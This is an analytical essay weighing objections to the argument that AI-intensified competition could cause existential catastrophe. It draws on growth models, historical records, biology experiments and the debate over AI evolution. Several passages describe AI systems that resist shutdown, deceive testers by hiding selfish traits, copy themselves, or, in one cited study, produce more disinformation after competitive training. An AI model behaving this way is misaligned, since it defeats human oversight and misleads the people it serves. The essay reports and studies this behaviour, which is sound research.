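# Objections to the argument that competition over AI leads to catastrophe

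## What does the argument say, and what do Grace and Young say against it?

The argument from multi-agent dynamics is one of several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk. It starts from the observation that competing people, firms and states can end up with an outcome that none of them would have chosen. Economists and biologists have long studied such situations, and "multi-agent dynamics" is a general name for them. Its further claim is that AI will make the competition more intense. Grace and Young (2024) give a short version in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published on 13 August 2024 as a snapshot of a page on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI.

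That wiki page, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, collects reasons to think that AI may cause human extinction or "drastically limit human influence over the long-run future". The second outcome would include a world where billions of people live on, perhaps in comfort, but automated firms and armies make all the important decisions and people cannot regain control of them. It would not include a recession, or a terrible war from which humanity recovered with its freedom of action intact. This wide definition helps an argument about competition, since a slow process could end in a loss of influence without killing anyone.

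### Two premises and two routes

The premises in the AI Impacts post are "Competition can produce outcomes undesirable to all parties" and "AI will increase the intensity of relevant competitions". The first covers two quite different ways that competition can lead to bad outcomes.

One is selection pressure, which makes whatever behaviour survives and spreads best become common, whether or not anyone wants it. The list on the wiki gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which bred to their own detriment until the government stepped in. A single rabbit could not have prevented the crowding by having fewer young, because the offspring of other rabbits would have filled the space.

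The other route is the high-stakes standoff, in which a few parties mean well and think hard, but the best strategy for each still endangers them all. Grace and Young cite nuclear weapons in the twentieth century as an example. Unlike selection, a standoff depends on foresight, since each side arms because it can imagine what the other might do.

### The pesticide example

*Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a longer AI Impacts wiki page by Grace, Young and Josh Hart, gives some examples. In one, a company could switch to a less dangerous but more expensive pesticide. If it does, it may lose business to a seller who uses the cheaper one, which then ends up on the fields anyway.

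Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to an experiment in early 1950, in which two researchers persuaded colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row; the story about prison sentences came later. For the pesticide case, suppose there are two firms and each outcome has an illustrative score, where higher is better.

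| | Firm B careful | Firm B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **Firm A careless** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B is careful, A scores 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A scores 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless. A therefore scores higher by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are careless and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had been careful.

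The scores have to represent more than profit. Two firms that cared only about money might be content with the cheap pesticide, and the harm would then fall on farm workers and people downstream, who are not players in the game. The result is undesirable to all parties only if the owners also dislike the harm or suffer from it.

If every company can use AI to search for ways of making money at other people's expense, competition might force all of them to use what they find. AI Impacts expects pesticide companies, for example, to face pressure to find chemicals that work better, but also chemicals whose harms are harder to trace back to the company.

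Another example on the page concerns working conditions and fits the selection route. Shoppers do not have the attention to be very sensitive to exact prices, so companies have some slack to treat employees better than they need to. If AI tools compared products much more thoroughly, companies might need the very lowest price to survive. Those that kept spending extra on their staff would have to stop or go out of business, and many workers would be worse off so that each customer could save a little. Customers would gain, so even in this example not everyone loses.

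### From worse competition to catastrophe

Neither example comes near an existential risk, and Grace and Young introduce them as changes that need not threaten humanity. If competition can produce outcomes that nobody wants, and AI intensifies competition, one may expect more such outcomes, or worse ones. But it does not follow that any of them will be as bad as extinction or a lasting loss of human influence. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs a further premise about how bad competition can get, and the post does not include one.

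The prisoner's dilemma cannot fill the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that its payoffs are ordinal, meaning they rank the outcomes without showing how far apart they are. A game can be a prisoner's dilemma whether its worst shared result is a mild disappointment or ruin. But if the two 1s in the table become minus 100 and the other payoffs stay the same, a firm with a careless rival does better to stay careful and take its 0, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. For the dilemma to survive at catastrophic stakes, being the only careful party has to be worse than the shared catastrophe, which is how a state might see disarming in front of an armed enemy. The word "intensity" is too vague to settle the matter, because AI might strengthen the temptation to defect, or spread the dilemma to dealings that had escaped it, without making the worst outcome any worse.

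In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in markets. The paper's examples, too, are deliberately smaller in scale than catastrophe.

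Grace and Young's own objections are brief. The AI Impacts post has one, that it is unclear whether AI will make the world's many competitive situations better or worse. The longer AI Impacts page has two. The first is that even if AI does make multi-agent dynamics worse on balance, the damage would not obviously reach existential scale: "We do not know of a case where the outcome is that bad." The second is that AI could also improve such dynamics, and this effect is not obviously smaller. The page mentions better information about who is ahead in an arms race, and AI agents that respond to nuclear attacks, which might shift the nuclear standoff for better or worse.

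The objection about scale directly challenges the missing premise. Unfortunately, the post, which came out four days after the last edit to the longer page, leaves this objection out. The objection about direction is weaker than it looks, because worsening one contest with the highest stakes would be enough for the argument, even if AI did not worsen competition on average. A critic would have to show that AI eases the dangerous contests in particular.

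Both lists of objections are provisional. The longer page is marked as incomplete, and one of its examples, about AI systems without consciousness, stops mid-sentence. Other writers make a related objection, that competitors can still coordinate on restraint, but neither text includes it.

### Hanson's growth model

The post names one person who has discussed the argument favourably, the economist Robin Hanson, for a 2001 paper. In a footnote, Young estimates an 80% chance that a person on such a list would have endorsed the argument in question at the time. The wiki's version of the list, which Young last edited on 15 August 2024, names nobody for this argument. The longer page quotes a sentence from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* about "Malthusian implications for population and wages". Thomas Malthus held that population grows until income per head falls towards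 subsistence.

Hanson takes a standard growth model and adds machines that can do a human's job. Output is Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ, where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machine workers, U. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, so U is zero and the competitive wage is αY/H, which rises with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers until these earn the same return as ordinary computers. From then on, at a constant interest rate, the wage is proportional to the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, so does the wage, and it can fall below what a person needs to live on if machines cost less than that to maintain.

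Output meanwhile grows much faster. The economy's steady growth rate is (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ), where a is the growth rate of technology, h is that of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson's deliberately conservative figures are α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with a at 1%, h at 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 35%. These give growth of 4.3% a year. When machines can replace workers, labour's share of 0.25 moves from the slow human term to the fast computer term, and growth rises to 45% a year. The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

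Human income need not collapse when wages do. In the sentence after the one on the wiki, Hanson notes that income per person may rise rapidly if people keep a constant fraction of capital, perhaps including the machines' wages. He also considers jobs in which customers insist on being served by a human. If these jobs keep a share of 0.05, human wages rise with output again, and the economy still doubles every 27 months.

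Hanson's model, then, describes ruin for anyone who lives by wages and owns nothing, in a world that is otherwise getting rich extraordinarily fast. Owners of capital gain, so the outcome is not undesirable to all parties. It becomes an existential risk only if people also lose their capital, through war, bad law or gradual dispossession, and Hanson does not model any of that. He is also unlikely to support the argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later.

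### Value erosion

Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later a director at Google DeepMind, gave a fuller statement of the argument in a 2020 essay on the Future of Humanity Institute's website and developed it in a handbook chapter, *AI Governance* (2022). He begins with a race in which the advantage of being first is so great that the parties trade safety for speed. He then extends the argument to other things that competitors can give up for performance, such as privacy and relative equality. Wherever keeping these puts a competitor at a disadvantage, pressure builds to give them up. Dafoe's illustration is Mark Zuckerberg's preparation for a hearing in Congress, where Zuckerberg planned to respond to any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies.

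Dafoe calls the process value erosion, the gradual loss of things people care about because those who give them up outcompete those who keep them. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the rest must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

Dafoe argues that, in the long run, the companies, countries or autonomous AI systems that have given up values that held them back could multiply and lock in the values they have left. People would then have lost their influence over the future without any single disaster, which would meet AI Impacts' definition. This is the premise missing from the post, but Dafoe offers it only as a possibility. He gives no probability for it and writes that the mechanisms need much more study.

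A reader of the essay for the Future of Humanity Institute objected that competition often rewards safety. Makers of cars and baby products advertise it, and where safety is missing, customers may not want it. For example, when Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, 2% of buyers took them. On this view, the problem with unsafe AI is that it harms third parties. Dafoe replied that by "safety" he meant only safety that does not help anyone win. He agreed that harm to third parties makes matters worse, but held that a competitor may rationally accept more danger, even to itself, to keep up.

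He also defined competitive pressure as the slope of the curve that relates a party's investment in winning to its chance of winning. The slope is flat in a lottery, and for a party far ahead or hopelessly behind, but it can be steep between close rivals. This definition gives "intensity" a usable meaning. It also narrows the claim, because competition doesn't endanger a value that helps its owner win.

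Dafoe sees some room for coordination, because gradual erosion may be easier to observe and manage than a sudden catastrophe, although its slowness may also keep people from paying attention in time. He also considers the objection that long-term trends have favoured humanity despite constant military and economic competition. He replies that the gains since the industrial revolution may have depended on the usefulness of human labour. Machines made workers more productive, and states needed educated and free citizens to be rich and strong. AI could end that arrangement if it replaces more labour than it complements, the same change that lowers wages in Hanson's model.

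## Has competition ever done harm on that scale, and what does the record prove?

Firms and states have competed for centuries with steadily better tools, and they have done terrible harm. Military rivalry alone brought two world wars and tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Yet there are more people than ever, and they are richer than their ancestors. When AI Impacts set out the argument from multi-agent dynamics, it could not name a case of competition that had ended in an existential catastrophe. Because competition has never caused one, a critic may reasonably expect that it won't in the future.

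In some industries, competition made a dangerous technology safer, which strengthens the objection. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, describes two such industries, aviation and nuclear power. Airline passengers want above all to arrive alive, so airlines publish their safety records, investigate every accident and risk financial ruin if they neglect safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. In nuclear power, the calculated risk of damage to a reactor core fell over the decades, although early critics had predicted that companies competing to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

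The biological record is also somewhat reassuring. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. He does not think this makes evolving AI harmless, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

An AI researcher makes a more general objection in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply to Grace and Young on the forum LessWrong. The researcher accepts both of their premises but calls their reasoning a generic "force multiplier" argument, because any technology amplifies what people do, including the harm. The same reasoning would have counted against electricity, which humanity survived even though it made factories and armies more powerful.

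### What made flying safe

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that competition need not erode safety, provided that buyers want safety, regulators insist on it and the law makes companies pay for harm. Airlines meet these conditions unusually well, because a crash kills customers in full public view. Tobacco companies did not meet them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the industry's campaign of several decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. Aviation and nuclear power therefore refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but Grace and Young say only that it can produce bad outcomes.

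It is doubtful whether AI will meet the condition, for two reasons that Boudry and Friederich concede. The first is that AI has so many uses that it could do harm in a great many ways, some of which nobody has thought of yet. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, and a weapons inspector can watch for uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing. The second is that the makers of deep learning systems often cannot explain or predict what their systems do, whereas engineers know how a reactor or an aircraft works.

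Boudry and Friederich answer each point. They argue that broad use will bring many kinds of testing and regulation, so people will shape AI systems in many ways at once. Opacity isn't new either, since farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous. But these answers defend the narrower claim that AI systems will not evolve to be selfish. Boudry and Friederich allow that regulation may still struggle to make AI safe, which matters more for the objection from history.

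Another difference is that the aviation industry, its regulators and the public were still there after each crash to act on its lessons. Nobody could do that after an accident that killed everyone or permanently removed people's power to correct it.

### Eighty years of nuclear rivalry

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and the rivals had strong reasons to keep arming. No nuclear war has followed in about eighty years. How much risk can that record rule out?

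Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war has the same chance p of happening each year, independent of other years. The chance of eighty years without one is then (1 − p)^80.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a war | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 99% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 5%, the world would have been extremely lucky to avoid one for eighty years. At 1%, avoiding war for that long would have been unremarkable, but a war within the next century would be more likely than not. Eighty years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%. The record is therefore good evidence that nuclear rivalry doesn't quickly end in catastrophe, but it does little to show that people can sustain that rivalry safely for centuries.

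The real risk was surely much higher on some days than on others. On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

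It is hard to say how close either incident came to war, since several people would still have had to make further mistakes. Their harmless outcome does not settle the question, because it would be unsurprising whether the risk was high or low. Both alarms would have passed without war one time in four if each had carried an even chance of war, and about four times in five if each had carried a one in ten chance. In both incidents, though, people had enough time to doubt a machine's warning, and a faster system of warning and response might remove that time.

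### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Some writers think the record is even weaker evidence than this, because nobody would be left to record human extinction. Any observer will look back on a history without one, however dangerous the past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops this point for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

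In the simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. That means a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive. Only 5 in 55 of the histories with survivors, or about 9%, therefore include an eruption, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high. If no one could survive an eruption, every survivor would see a record without one, whatever the true chance was. They conclude that such a record should give us no confidence at all.

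The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even though we could not have had different evidence. The calculation above starts from the true chance and works out what survivors will probably see. Survivors need to reason in the other direction, from what they see to the true chance, and their survival is part of the evidence. Suppose that an eruption is always fatal and that people have lived through ten periods. If the risk in each period were 50%, their chance of surviving this long would have been about 0.1%, but if the risk were 1%, it would have been about 90%. Their survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower risk.

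Thomas also imagines a Martian who was never in danger and studies the history of Earth. She could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so no one would object if she took a long record without catastrophe as a sign of low risk. A person on Earth with the same records has the same evidence, except that he knows he is the one on Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change the estimate. Thomas expects some dispute about an earlier step, about how to reason about chances when the outcome affects how many observers will exist.

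*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It makes the original argument work only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that we should count ourselves among a very particular group of observers. The second assumption is the bigger problem, because choosing a different group gives a different answer.

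Thomas has the stronger argument, but the dispute matters less for competition than for asteroids. Many nuclear wars would leave survivors. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the event in the example, its past record would understate the event's true chance by only about 5%. A lasting loss of human influence would also leave observers, who could record it. The absence of such a loss from recorded history is therefore ordinary evidence, whichever side is right about extinction.

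Boudry's parasite example raises a more familiar problem, survivorship bias. A parasite that wiped out its only host would normally die with it, so biologists who study living parasites see the pairs that lasted. Thomas compares a similar mistake to choosing ten people who are already 100 and concluding from their survival that their diet is good for the heart. A count of living parasites would make parasites look more restrained than they are, though they may still be as restrained as Boudry thinks.

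### Bacteria that competed themselves to extinction

In some laboratory experiments, competition has wiped out whole populations. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating. Its cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where some turn into hardy spores. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported in 2003 that cheaters, which benefit from this cooperation without contributing their share, can drive a population extinct once they become common.

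Populations can also collapse without cheating. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, took nine bacterial strains from distant places, each able to form spores on its own, and starved them together in every possible pair. In most pairs, the two strains harmed each other and produced fewer spores in total. Some mixed populations died out, so the experiment resembles war more than free-riding.

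Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, followed a collapse in more detail. They grew another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, on gelatin, which it can eat only after releasing enzymes that break the gelatin down. Making the enzymes takes energy, and any nearby cell can eat the broken-down gelatin. Fresh food flowed steadily into the vessel while the culture flowed out, so the bacteria had to keep multiplying or be washed away. Two cultures made up of cooperators, which make the enzymes, held steady for eight days. Four others started with 10% cheaters, which make none. Three of these fell below the level the instruments could detect, with cheaters making up about 80% of the cells, and the fourth shrank to a low density.

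These results count against any general rule that competition stops before it destroys the competitors. Selection has no foresight, and the cheaters kept spreading even as the food supply they depended on failed. Biologists use the term "evolutionary suicide" for cases where a population adapts in a way that undermines its own survival. Such cases are common in mathematical models, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that experimenters have given them little attention.

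The experiments are much weaker evidence about how likely people are to suffer the same fate. Lynn and colleagues chose conditions in which every cell depended on one shared good, the culture was thoroughly mixed and the outflow constantly removed cells. In an ordinary flask, cheaters can halt growth without wiping out the population. Bacteria also have defences. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes *Myxococcus* cooperators that evolved a way to punish cheaters after long exposure to them, and *Pseudomonas* cells that poison cheaters with cyanide. People can punish cheaters too, and unlike bacteria they can see a collapse coming. Each experiment wiped out only the population of one vessel, while the species survived elsewhere. Humanity would have no such reserve if the whole world came to depend on the same failing system.

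### When competitors no longer need people

The most serious reply to the objection from history, which Dafoe had already suggested, is that past competitors could not do without people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need, more than goodwill, has kept economies and states roughly in line with human interests. Firms needed workers and customers. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. States needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator had to staff the police with people who might refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Some societies did appalling things, but those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

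This is also the best answer to the comparison with electricity. Earlier technologies made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI may take over that judgement too, and then a firm or an army could stay competitive without keeping people healthy, educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area would speed up losses in others, because companies that profit from replacing people could spend the profits on influencing laws and opinion.

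In the milder result they describe, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but decide less and less. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even while the economy booms by the usual measures.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the whole historical record comes from a time when competitors needed people, so it is a poor guide to a time when they do not. The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar income instead of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments are freer to ignore their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. This supports their view of the direction of change but does not show how far the change would go, since these governments still rely on people to run and defend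 the country.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the sociology of *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating technology as the driving force and society as merely yielding to it. The paper's feedback loops all make matters worse. But people respond to what they expect, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. A society that expected to lose control to AI would probably organise, protest and fight over it long before the loss was complete.

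The criticism is fair about the feedback loops, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and they argue that resistance would get harder with time. Strikes and revolts have worked partly because employers and rulers needed the people who took part. AI could replace the strikers and help the police stop a revolt before it began. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while their work is still needed. Jedlička gives some reason to think they would resist early, since the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke opposition, but he expects serious social conflict and does not argue that it would end well.

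## Does competition select against human values?

If firms and armies stop needing people, much will depend on what the AI systems that replace them are like. Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will shape these systems, with bad results. He expects the most influential ones to be selfish even if many developers don't want this. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has a motive. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is a program that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job.

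### Why selfish systems might spread

Evolution by natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), they resemble the ones they derive from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants leave more copies than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three. Companies and armies adapt AI systems to different jobs. Developers build new systems from old ones, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. Customers adopt some systems far more widely than others.

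Selfish systems should then spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has all the same options and can sometimes also profit from a crime. Its owner does a little better, so other companies copy the approach. Similarly, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and a system that only looks useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

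Hendrycks also expects that the mechanisms that make animals help each other would not lead AI systems to help people. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, which may feed them in return later, but people would have little to offer AI systems far more capable than themselves. Evolution also favours helping close relatives, and an AI system's closest relatives would be other AI systems.

Hendrycks concludes that natural selection among AI systems is assured and that only its intensity is in question. But Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection also don't determine which traits it favors. This follows from the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites. When copies are exact, the average of a trait z changes in each generation by Cov(w, z) / w̄, where w is the number of copies a system leaves and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of all systems deceive their users. If a deceptive system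 leaves 1.1 copies for every copy an honest one leaves, the deceptive share rises to 52.4% in one generation. If users notice the deception and a deceptive system leaves only 0.9, the share falls to 47.4%, even though Lewontin's conditions still hold.

### Breeding and blind selection

Dog breeding also meets the conditions. Dogs differ, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich use this example to argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". The minimal meaning is enough to show that AI systems evolve. But his prediction that they will be selfish draws on what happens in the wild, where no agent with foresight decides what to copy. Under domestication, people decide which systems to copy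 and keep, so the outcome depends on what they want.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and Boudry and Friederich apply his scheme to AI. In textbook Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from very few parents, change comes in small steps, and nobody plans the result. AI developers borrow from many earlier systems, including their competitors' systems. They sometimes replace a whole design, and they have some idea of what a change will do. Above all, they choose what to release, and GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 survived competition with other models and made slightly altered copies of itself.

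On this view, customers, regulators and courts decide which products survive, even in a ruthless market where products die out quickly, and that is how flying became safer. But domesticated AI systems would not necessarily be safe. An army could breed them to be lethal, much as people bred some dogs to fight.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix. He writes that people who choose between AI systems mostly choose what keeps them competitive, whether or not it is safest. A developer who breeds a gentler but less effective system may lose to one who does not. This reply is important to the argument from multi-agent dynamics because value erosion does not require AI systems with drives of their own. Even if the systems were perfectly obedient, competition could make their owners each feel forced to give up something they cared about. Boudry and Friederich have good grounds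 for doubting that a market will breed machines with an animal's urge to survive and dominate, but their objection does not remove the danger of value erosion.

They do agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision. If such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, they could well evolve to resist being switched off. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection would not be blind. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models an intermediate case, in which the systems design the next generation but people still control selection by deciding which systems receive computing power.

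Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. A system that understood how people were choosing might, during tests, hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish to have a reason for hiding its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever correcting the trend. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it offers little reassurance if selfish traits can arise in some other way, such as by accident in training. Testers would then remove only the systems whose faults they could see.

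### The exchange in PNAS

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. This is nearly the distinction between domestication and blind selection, but they are much less confident that breeding will stay safe.

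Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for size, which made neither harder to control. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help a system escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper, adds that any imperfect control would select for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

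In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of his PNAS commentary, Boudry answers that intelligence does not bring a wish to escape. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. Chess is an easy test, though, because a chess program can act only on the board.

Another dispute concerns who does the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and criminals all shape which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan. He adds that breeders' different aims make it less likely that every lineage will turn out the same, and that if criminals breed harmful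 systems, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but when thousands of people each select for their own purposes, nobody chooses the overall result, and that is the situation that worries Grace and Young.

Software has evolved blindly before, in sealed environments. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving closer to blind evolution, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves. Boudry points out that people still set the coding tests used to select which agents produce new versions.

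In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that people can judge very complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without being explicitly told to. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but they think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

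Boudry answered that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and that breeders have long judged by outward traits. He thinks some AI systems probably will go feral one day. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI systems hunting the feral ones. But Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because the viruses copy themselves without mutating. Decades of containing them therefore tell us little about software that evolves.

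The two camps disagree mainly about how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario, and neither offers a way to measure the distance. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors examine five properties of an AI system and its surroundings:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
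- whether it has ways of varying them, such as rewriting its own code;
- whether anything selects among the variants, including market success or skill at evading controls;
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as cloud computing or robots.

Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful agents keep records of each system's ancestry and observe fixed limits, including a ban on systems that acquire cloud computing on their own. The test, in their words, is "Can this system become a lineage?" Their proposal makes the dispute easier to settle, although they do not say how much of each property would be too much.

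### How much do values cost?

Even if selection is as undirected and intense as Hendrycks fears, human values may survive it, because competition removes a value only if it puts its holder at a disadvantage. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Although the Locusts devote no resources to happiness, Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast by putting off happiness until there was nothing left to colonise.

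In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry little more than an instruction to create good lives later. A self-copying probe must hold an enormous amount of information to navigate and build, and Shulman guessed that the instruction might add one part in a billion. Because the probe also carries fuel, shielding and machinery, the instruction might slow it by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Even that difference in speed would ruin them over an unlimited distance, but the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end long before the gap mattered. Error-correcting codes could protect the instruction from mutation on the way.

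Hanson's earlier chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, is bleaker. It describes colonists who spend very little on luxuries, because those who spend more fall behind and vanish from the leading edge. In reply to Shulman, Hanson accepted that patient colonists could end up with a large share, but said this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Someone would still have to do the programming in time. Hanson's chapter suggests that a strong central government could determine the colonists' character before they left, but would lose control once enough of them were far away.

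Shulman's case works because selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot remove a value that does not yet affect behaviour. The same reasoning raises a concern when people select AI systems, because a system with bad aims could behave as they wished until they could no longer correct it.

People cannot postpone most of what they value until a competition ends. They need food, land and rest every year, and if a society gives up privacy or fair treatment for a century, everyone who lives in that century goes without. Any disadvantage from protecting these values therefore recurs and compounds. If two rivals start out equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows more slowly because of its values, the gap between them widens every year.

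| Slower rival's yearly growth | Its share of the total after 50 years | Its share after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 49% | 45% |
| 9% | 39% | 14% |
| 5% | 9% | Less than 0.01% |

A rival that gives up half its growth becomes almost irrelevant within a lifetime, while one that gives up a hundredth of it remains nearly an equal for two centuries. The slower rival can still grow much richer, since growth of 9% a year would multiply its wealth 74 times in 50 years. Having a small share of the total becomes dangerous if a larger rival can use its wealth to outbid, conquer or regulate the smaller one. Shulman's colonists avoid this danger if settled star systems are easy to defend, as Hanson's chapter assumes, but companies and countries on Earth have no such protection.

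### AI systems under competition

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training AI models to win customers, votes and attention would make them less honest. El and Zou used two small language models, Qwen and Llama. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, played by another AI model, chose between them. The model was then trained on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant, it also learned to predict the customers' reasoning. El and Zou did the same with election messages and social media posts, and used another model to check the results for falsehoods and other harms.

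Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most strikingly, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while its posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

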